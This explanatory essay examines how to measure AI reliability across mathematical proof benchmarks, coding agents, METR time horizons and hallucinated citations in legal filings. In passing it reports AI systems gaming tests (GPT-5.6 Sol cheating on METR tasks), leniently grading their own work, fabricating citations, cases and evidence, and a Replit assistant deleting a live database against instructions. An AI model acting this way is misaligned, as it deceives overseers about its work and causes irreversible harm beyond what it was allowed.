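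The ten problems weren't a representative sample of research mathematics either. Contributors first tried their problems on several public models for up to half an hour, and the organizers dropped two candidates after a model found that existing papers more or less settled them. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten, so the success rates exclude problems that fairly strong models could solve in that time. But every problem had a short proof, which may not be true of most open problems. ProofCouncil's success rate on the problems mathematicians ordinarily work on could be higher or lower than 60%.

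### Correct proofs without credit

One of the contributors, Richard Schwartz, had recently settled an old question about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. For First Proof, he posed a variant that his published theorem didn't directly cover. He wrote beforehand that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own.

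Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line in places, down to the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two older works on the subject but not Schwartz. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately. It passed anyway because they had told the referees to pass any comprehensible and correct solution, however bad its citations.

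That rule makes sense for testing whether a model can produce correct mathematics. But a mathematician who submitted the same pages under their own name could be in serious trouble. Someone deciding whether to use the system for research would therefore want a stricter rule, which would give a lower success rate.

Some bad citations also hid mathematical failures. ChatGPT's solution to Guth's problem quoted a theorem that was practically equivalent to what it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's papers, which contains no such theorem. The referees often found that a solution gave the routine steps in great detail but justified the hardest one only with an appeal to "standard arguments".

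### The cost of refereeing

Proofs like these are tiring to check because a long, careful passage may cover only the easy part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions in about six hours. Grading the 39 solutions from all four systems required 30 specialists, who met at Harvard for two days, and at least 78 reports.

Specialists were necessary because some of the errors were subtle. On a problem about an equation with random noise, ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere (with possible exceptions too rare to affect a probability). The proof depended on the difference, and the editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to find the mistake. With another solution, the referees spent a long time trying to fill a gap themselves. They decided the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and the solution failed.

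Using models to grade proofs can save money, but they tend to give marks that are too high. *QEDBench* (2026) compares AI and human grades for university-level proofs and finds that some models gave higher marks than people did. Llama 4 Maverick was the worst of these, inflating the average mark by up to 0.36. For comparison, human graders gave the proofs of the best model in the study an average of 0.91. The grading models are now old, and newer ones may grade better.

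Models also seem to be lenient with their own work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Ansatz in which a separate AI verifier checks each claim before other agents can use it. When agents reviewed their own claims instead, they rejected 3 of 831. A fresh verifier then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, and the verifier could also be wrong, but the size of the difference suggests that self-review catches few mistakes.

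### Penalties for wrong proofs

Wrong proofs waste referees' time, so First Proof changed the scoring for its third batch in October 2026 to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). Referees marked correctness from −1 to 1, a blank answer earned zero, and a solution counted as correct if its average mark was at least 0.5.

A simplified version of the rule shows how this changes the incentives. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, a system that is right with probability $p$ can expect

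$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

from submitting, which is better than zero only if $p$ is more than ½. In the second batch a wrong proof cost nothing extra, so a system with even a 5% chance of being right might as well submit.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, each of which again had a single attempt at ten unpublished problems. ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. MerLean, an academic harness, solved four, and Siege, an Anthropic harness that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Humanize solved none. It runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it.

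Siege answered five of the ten problems and got three of those right (60%), while MerLean answered all ten and got four right (40%). Under the simplified rule, Siege would get 3 − 2 = 1 point and MerLean 4 − 6 = −2, although MerLean solved more problems. MerLean is probably the better choice for a mathematician who can check the proofs by computer, but Siege might be better for one who has to read them all.

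It would therefore be a mistake to pool the batches and say, for instance, that ProofCouncil has solved 15 problems out of 20. In the second batch, a system had nearly always tried the problems it didn't solve. In the third, a system with a 40% chance of solving a problem might sensibly have submitted no answer. The standard for passing also changed from an editorial verdict to an average score, and the limit on the length of the known proofs rose from eight pages to twelve.

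First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the second batch. OpenAI's model went from five to seven. ProofCouncil went from six to nine, which is a gain of two only if it is credited with the second-batch problem on which it returned nothing. The improvement is probably real, since penalties don't help a system solve problems and may lead it to leave some blank. But the October problems may have been easier for AI, and nobody ran the June systems on them to check. Costs also fell, to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model.

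Ten problems are also too few to separate systems that are fairly close in ability. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra had different results on only four problems, of which ProofCouncil solved three and GPT-6 Astra one. If the two systems were equally good and chance decided which of them solved each of those four, a split at least that uneven would occur five times in eight. Humanize's score of zero is more informative because all its submissions had major errors.

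The referees in this batch marked attribution and exposition separately from correctness. They found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's, which gives a rough idea of how much lower the success rate would be if solutions needed proper credit as well as a correct proof.

### A random sample of conjectures

First Proof's problems all had known solutions, and its organizers selected them partly for balance and difficulty. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew theirs at random. They built a dataset called OpenConjecture from conjectures in recent mathematics papers, used models to filter out those already settled, picked 200 of the remaining papers, and took one conjecture from each.

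Each conjecture went through up to three passes with different OpenAI models. It went on to the next pass only if the model had responded that it couldn't settle the conjecture, and the next model had access to the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | New counterexamples | New proofs | Conjectures with a proposed answer so far | Median cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
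| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | 54% | $0.41 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | 63% | $1.71 |

The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each answer then went to a new instance of the model that produced it for review, and 84% passed. No expert has checked the answers. At First Proof's ratio of referees to solutions, checking all 125 would take nearly a hundred specialists. Jenne and colleagues warn against interpreting the numbers as rates of newly solved open problems.

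There are good reasons for the warning even if every answer is logically correct. In the first two passes, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the counterexamples that passed review as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. Some exploited an assumption that the conjecture's authors had probably taken for granted. One model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another used a graph with a single vertex and labelled it a "literal counterexample". The models had been instructed to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

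Some of the proofs were also less original than they looked. In nine cases, a paper published after the conjecture was posed had already settled it, and only three of those nine proofs included an independent argument. Models therefore probably found a correct, new answer to the intended question for well below 63% of the conjectures, but the exact share is unknown.

The high proportion of counterexamples seems to support Gowers's suspicion that models are especially good at finding them. But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21%) among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release. Differences between the two sets of problems may explain much of the gap. Mathematics papers often include conjectures that nobody has yet tried hard to refute, and a model can quickly refute the weak ones. By the third pass, when the easiest conjectures were gone, the models were producing more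 proofs than counterexamples.

### Problem set, budget and grader

A success rate depends on the model, the problems, the budget and the grader. In June, the UCLA harness received passing grades on five of the ten problems in First Proof's second batch. A group that includes several of its developers later ran Ansatz on the same ten problems and recorded passes on all of them. The two scores measure different things, so they don't show that Ansatz is twice as good, though it may well be better.

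The earlier harness had 24 hours and used about 60 million tokens, while Ansatz used 922 million. Referees graded the earlier harness's result, and an AI verifier graded Ansatz's. One of Ansatz's ten passes was only a partial solution, which counted as a pass under the study's criterion. Jiang and colleagues say that these outcomes are not the same as expert validation.

They also ran Ansatz on the third batch. It solved eight problems within its time limit, and a ninth after they lifted the limit for the remaining two. Either total is legitimate, as long as readers know whether the limit applied. The first is more relevant to someone with one afternoon and a small budget, and the second to a company that can leave its agents running for days.

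A success rate is less precise when it is based on fewer problems. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on seven of the ten third-batch problems. If those ten had been a random sample from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate would be about 35% to 93%. The same calculation for OpenConjecture's 125 proposed answers out of 200 gives a range of roughly 55% to 69%. OpenConjecture's estimate is more precise, but it measures how often models say they are right, while the smaller study used expert referees to measure how often they are right.

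When problems have fixed answers, a computer can grade hundreds of responses at almost no cost, but the grades are reliable only if the official answers are correct. FrontierMath, a widely used test from the research organization Epoch AI, has 350 such problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Balakin, Bóna and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026, after reviewers found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12. Models that had correctly solved a problem with a wrong official answer had received no credit for it.

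## Repeated runs and usable code in software engineering

A company that buys a coding tool will use it thousands of times, mostly on routine work, so one brilliant program is weak evidence that the tool is worth having. Programmers want to know how often the tool works and whether they can use the code it writes, because a program that gives the right answer today may be hard to change next year.

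Programmers rerun a software project's automated tests after nearly every change, and they call a test "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. A flaky test is often worse than no test, because people learn to ignore it. Language models are flaky by design, since software picks their words partly at random.

Researchers who study this mostly test agents, which are models running in a harness that lets them edit files, run commands and act on the results.

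### At least once or every time

There are two opposite ways to summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ and the runs are independent,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^\wedge k = p^k.$$

For a model that succeeds 30% of the time, pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds) is about 94%, and pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) is about 0.007%. Pass@8 matters to someone who can recognize a right answer and discard the others, or to someone worried that a model might succeed once at something dangerous. An airline whose agent has to give eight customers with the same complaint the same refund needs to look at pass^8.

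On a benchmark, these figures are averages over many tasks, and they depend on how failures are spread across those tasks. Suppose one model has a 30% chance of solving each task, while another always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both have the same success rate on a single run. But the second model's pass@8 and pass^8 are both 30%, so retries don't help, and a user who knows which tasks it can solve may rely on it completely for those.

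Real models fall in between. OpenAI tested two of its models on SRE-Bench, which requires them to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks that it failed every time. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

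OpenAI's figures don't include the share of tasks that Astra solved on all four attempts (pass^4). If the 88.0% is an average over the same four attempts, pass^4 is between 54% and 84%. Where it falls in that range would matter a lot to a programmer who wanted to let the model do this kind of work unsupervised.

### The Princeton reliability study

Even pass^k covers only part of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four concerns that recur in how aviation, nuclear power and other industries certify dangerous equipment. The Princeton group turned these concerns into twelve metrics and presented the results at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

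| Dimension | Question | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing on identical runs? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, cost |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change slightly? | Success with faulty tools, reformatted data, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination, and a Brier score that combines them |
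| Safety | How bad are its failures? | Share of tasks without broken rules, severity of the harm |

An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that reported 70% confidence every time and was right on 70% of tasks would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

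To measure outcome consistency, the study gives each task a score equal to

$$1-4q(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task, and then averages the scores over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task that it fails in all five. An airline agent that approves a refund in three runs and refuses it in two gets 0.04 for that task.

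This formula measures how repeatable an agent's results are, not how good they are. If an agent's chance of solving each task rose from 10% to 50%, it would solve five times as many tasks, but its score would fall from about 0.64 to about zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model is partway through learning something.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve searching the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model did every task five times, and the researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

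Over those 24 months, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better calibrated, but they remained inconsistent from run to run. Most models handled a crashed tool well, yet many did worse when the same request was reworded, a weakness that testing with only one wording would miss.

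Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. That may be right, but the outcome formula also counts repeated failure as consistency, so smaller models may score well because they fail the same tasks every time.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The researchers warn that they tested only two benchmarks, with one harness each. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

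Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because current models are nowhere near always right on realistic tasks. They accept the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, but only for a model that is always right.

The objection is stronger for a model that is nearly always right. Such a model might answer 97% of easy questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly five times in a row.

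The model's failure rate rises from 3% to 14% under the stricter rule. Chance alone can explain a rise of this size, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on every question will get five independent tries in a row right only 86% of the time. Such a model isn't erratic, but a bank would be unlikely to let it approve payments unsupervised.

### Time horizons

Easy questions can't show how well a model does a job that takes a person all day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent will complete half the time.

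To find it, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR can read off an 80% horizon from the same curve, and it is usually far shorter. For GPT-5 the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's figures as quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

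Those two numbers imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which is a very gentle slope. On that curve, GPT-5 would still solve nearly 40% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

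Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer because the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks, not luck. A programmer who learns which tasks the model reliably solves can get a success rate well above 50% by giving it only those.

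A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can replace an employee for a day, because METR's tasks are self-contained, their results can be scored by software, and the people it times are new to the code.

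The error bars on time horizons are now very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, blames a shortage of long tasks, many of which have human times that were estimated rather than measured. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks METR was using in mid-2026 were meant to take 16 hours or more.

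The horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating, where a model passes by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that this choice affects its horizon more than any other factor. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways.

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
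| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems right for anyone who wants the task done, but it didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

METR's trend is more trustworthy than its estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks took people. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as people ordinarily differ, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3.

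The doublings are also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) statistically analyzes 228 tasks and 26 models and concludes that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is harsher and calls the tasks contrived and the human sample tiny and biased. METR has been open about the problem with the tasks. The problem with the human sample is serious for anyone who wants to take "12 hours" literally, but it matters less for comparing models, since they are all measured against the same human times.

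METR's latest update, published on November 20, 2026, added much longer tasks and found that the length of tasks models can complete was still growing. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also added work that requires judgment, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are quickly getting better at the skills that AI research requires, and that it is becoming more difficult to measure those skills.

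Two days before the update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures on its own researchers' use of agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while METR's figure is about a week. Success also varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models.

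In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks data of this kind should replace forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. His comparison with the best models available in September implies horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

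Naam is right that a benchmark with clean tasks favours the agents. But he derived the long horizons in his comparison from another index of model ability, not from METR's measurements, so they could be wrong by a large factor. The internal tasks also differ in ways unrelated to length. A researcher may delegate a badly described task, or an impossible one, and the agent's failure then counts against it. (Naam discusses impossible tasks in a reply to his critics.) Both horizons are probably roughly right for different kinds of work. A company with messy code should plan around the shorter one, and someone who can write a precise specification and an automatic test may get closer to the longer one.

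### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Automatic tests can also overrate a model's work. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, and software checks whether the change passes a set of tests. In a real project, a maintainer would then decide whether the change becomes part of the program.

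METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. Nearly all these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and they weren't told which changes came from AI.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human changes, even though all of them were already part of the software. On average, they rated the human changes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so maintainers evidently disagree about the final details. METR used the 68% as its baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

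On this adjusted scale, maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was about 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though they had passed tests written to detect such failures. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of them.

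With only 47 human changes in the baseline, the true human acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the model's score of 50% might really be as low as 43% or as high as 63%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Including it is unlikely to close a gap of 24 points, but it makes comparisons with people less precise than they look.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can normally revise after comments, and better prompting might have fixed many of the style problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the 24 points aren't a reliable estimate for the models of December 2026. The limits of testing probably still apply to newer models, because tests check only what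 somebody thought to write a test for.

Newer models may still have trouble judging when to hold back correct code. Surge AI's benchmark sudo L7 has 60 coding tasks that require an agent to choose a design, spot hidden risks, and recognize when working code should not be released. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the best score, 50.6%, while the generally stronger Claude Fable 5.1 scores 32.2%. Surge AI sells data for training and testing models, so it has some interest in showing that models need more of it. With 60 tasks, ten-point differences between models could also be due to chance.

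### Whether the tools save time

Code that needs a lot of correction can take up more time than it saves. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools tested in the trial are now out of date. METR's follow-up in February 2026 pointed towards a speed-up, but METR considered the new data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. This is another selection effect, and it probably makes the benefit look too small, since people would hold back the tasks where AI helps most. It also suggests that the developers thought the tools were worth having. Their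 opinion deserves some weight, although the first trial showed that such opinions can be badly wrong.

The first trial and the maintainer study support each other. METR points out that the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified at the time of the trial, which made the slowdown hard to believe. The slowdown is more plausible if the developers had to repair much of the code that would have passed such tests.

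A more recent measure of usable work is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

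The index covers more than programming, so it can't be used to update the maintainer study directly. But a rise from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is a good reason to distrust any conclusion about usable work based on models from 2025. A success rate of 41% could save a great deal of money for an agency that inspects everything before delivery, though a client who received the work unchecked would be disappointed more often than not.

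### Building a reliable system from an unreliable model

Many programmers think this is the wrong way to measure models, because engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. For example, the internet often loses pieces of messages, and software detects the loss and resends them. On this view, a model that succeeds 30% of the time is good enough if a harness can run it repeatedly, test each result and keep one that works. The system's success rate is then close to the model's pass@k, not its pass^k.

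This argument is strong where the tests are good, but it is easy to underestimate how good they have to be. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 attempts, the tests accept 30 correct programs and 7 wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 81% of the time. Running the model up to eight times raises the chance of getting at least one accepted program to about 98%, but that program is still correct only 81% of the time. To raise that figure to 99%, the tests would have to reject all but about 0.4% of the wrong programs.

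The problem is worse for difficult tasks. If the model is right only 3% of the time, then out of 100 programs the same tests accept 3 correct ones and nearly 10 wrong ones, so a program that passes is probably wrong. People are most tempted to retry on tasks the model usually fails, where passing the tests is the weakest evidence that a program is correct. Models that cheat make the problem worse because they search for gaps in the tests. Retries can't help with tasks a model always fails, which may be why the UCLA harness did no better than a single prompt in First Proof.

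A human reviewer can catch much of what the tests miss. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. A programmer can read a bad suggestion and ignore it, but a customer-service agent's mistake takes effect at once. They argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if nobody checks its work.

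Agents can write code much faster than people can review it, which makes discrimination a valuable metric in the Princeton study. It measures how well an agent's confidence separates its correct work from its mistakes. If an agent discriminates well, a team can accept the half of its changes with the highest confidence and spend its time reviewing the rest. Newer models had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest were worse.

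Some actions also cause damage before anyone can review them. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Running the assistant again would not have restored the data. Engineers guard against such damage by keeping backups, limiting what an agent can access or change, and having it work on a copy first, as many already do with new employees.

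## Checking every citation in legal work

A lawyer files one brief and, by signing it, vouches for every authority in it, whereas a programmer can run a model eight times and keep the program that passes the tests. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. If one cited case is invented, the lawyer can't defend the brief by pointing out that the other nineteen are real.

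This is strict, but it makes sense in a common-law system, where earlier decisions bind or guide later ones. Lawyers often argue that the court should rule for their client mainly because a higher court ruled that way in a similar case. If that case doesn't exist, a judge who trusts the brief will apply law that no court ever made, and other lawyers can then cite the judge's decision. Even if somebody catches the error, the other side has already paid its lawyers to search for the case.

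Courts forgive small slips, such as a wrong page number. Vaquill AI, which sells legal data, points to the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, which says that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. But a tool's low average error rate does not excuse an error that reaches the judge.

### Twenty citations at 99%

Suppose a model drafts a brief with 20 citations, and each has a 99% chance of being sound. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are sound is

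$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

which leaves an 18% chance of at least one bad citation. For 99% of such briefs to be clean, each citation would need a 99.95% chance of being sound.

Errors probably aren't independent, since a model that has invented one case to support a point may well invent several. If every faulty brief contained four bad citations, the same 1% error rate would affect only 5% of briefs. But the share of faulty briefs can't go much above 18%. At 1% per citation, there are 0.2 bad citations per brief on average, so at most 20% of briefs can contain one.

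If a lawyer looks up every citation and catches 95% of the bad ones, the share of faulty briefs falls from 18% to 1%. Whether the model still saves time depends on how long the checks take, and some errors take much longer to find than others.

### Fabricated, misquoted and misread cases

| Error | What is wrong | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated case | No such decision exists | Look it up |
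| False quotation | The decision exists but doesn't contain the quoted words | Search its text |
| Misrepresented case | The decision exists but doesn't support the claim | Read it and decide what it stands for |

*A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reports that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination in court incidents up to mid-December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. This order may partly reflect how easy each type is to catch. Anyone with a legal database can check whether a case exists, but a misreading may go unnoticed unless the judge or the other side knows the case or takes the time to read it.

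Removing fabricated quotations or cases from a brief can leave other errors in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery. In January, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. He had removed the quotation marks but left the wrong descriptions of the cases. Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported, and the court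 called this a coverup.

Software that only confirms that cases exist has the same weakness. If half the bad citations in the 20-citation brief are fabrications and half are misreadings, a program that catches every fabrication would lower the chance of a faulty brief from 18% to just under 10%. The remaining errors would be misreadings, which take the longest to find.

Checking citations of law does not catch made-up evidence. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer for a murder conviction appeal that included police testimony made up by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

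### Sanctions since Mata v. Avianca

The first widely publicized case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York, P. Kevin Castel, found that the claimant's lawyers had cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more fake citations. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, largely because they had failed to admit the mistake.

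*Mata* also contained all three kinds of error. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented authorities in the case.

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this hope naive. His post described a new database that already listed 116 court decisions involving hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, had started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court. It had 690 cases by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and 1,455 by May 2026. On November 23, 2026, it had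 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

Federal appeals courts turned to the subject seriously in 2026. The harshest appeals ruling that Vaquill AI describes is the Ninth Circuit's June decision in *Lnu v. Blanche*. The court fined the lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to file certifications for two years. As in *Mata*, the lawyers' later conduct was a large part of the offence. They had filed a "Motion to Correct" that didn't disclose their use of AI, and the court wrote that if they had disclosed it and apologized, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted." The Fifth Circuit said much the same about a lawyer it fined $2,500 in February.

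In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April, the lawyer used CoCounsel, a tool sold to lawyers by the company behind Westlaw, one of the main legal databases. The Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." So lawyers who use a specialist product still have a duty to check its citations.

Not every entry in the database ends in punishment. Vaquill AI downloaded the data in October and counted 587 US entries that involved a lawyer. Only 116 of these were marked as professional sanctions, and 158 recorded a payment. The payments, which include fines and the other side's legal fees, had a median of $3,000. A lawyer can be suspended for citing one invented case, but many receive only a warning.

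The size of a penalty is poor evidence about the model, because a lawyer who confesses immediately and one who lies for a month may have used the same tool and received the same fake case.

### Failures without a total

The database lists more than 2,300 cases, but it can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain citation errors. American courts alone receive millions of filings a year, and nobody knows how many of them a model helped to write. Unlike in mathematics, which lacks a record of the failures, courts write about them, but nobody records the AI-assisted briefs in which every citation was fine.

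Several things have to happen before a case can reach the list. Let $U$ be the number of filings drafted with AI, $p$ the share in which the model includes a bad citation, $m$ the share of those that the lawyer fails to fix, and $d$ the share of the remainder that a court notices and discusses. The number of reported cases is then about

$$N = U \times p \times m \times d.$$

Suppose a model errs in 5% of a million filings, lawyers miss 2% of the faulty ones, and courts notice half of those. That produces 500 cases. If lawyers and courts caught errors at the same rates, a model that errs in 50% of filings, ten times as often, would also produce 500 cases from 100,000 filings.

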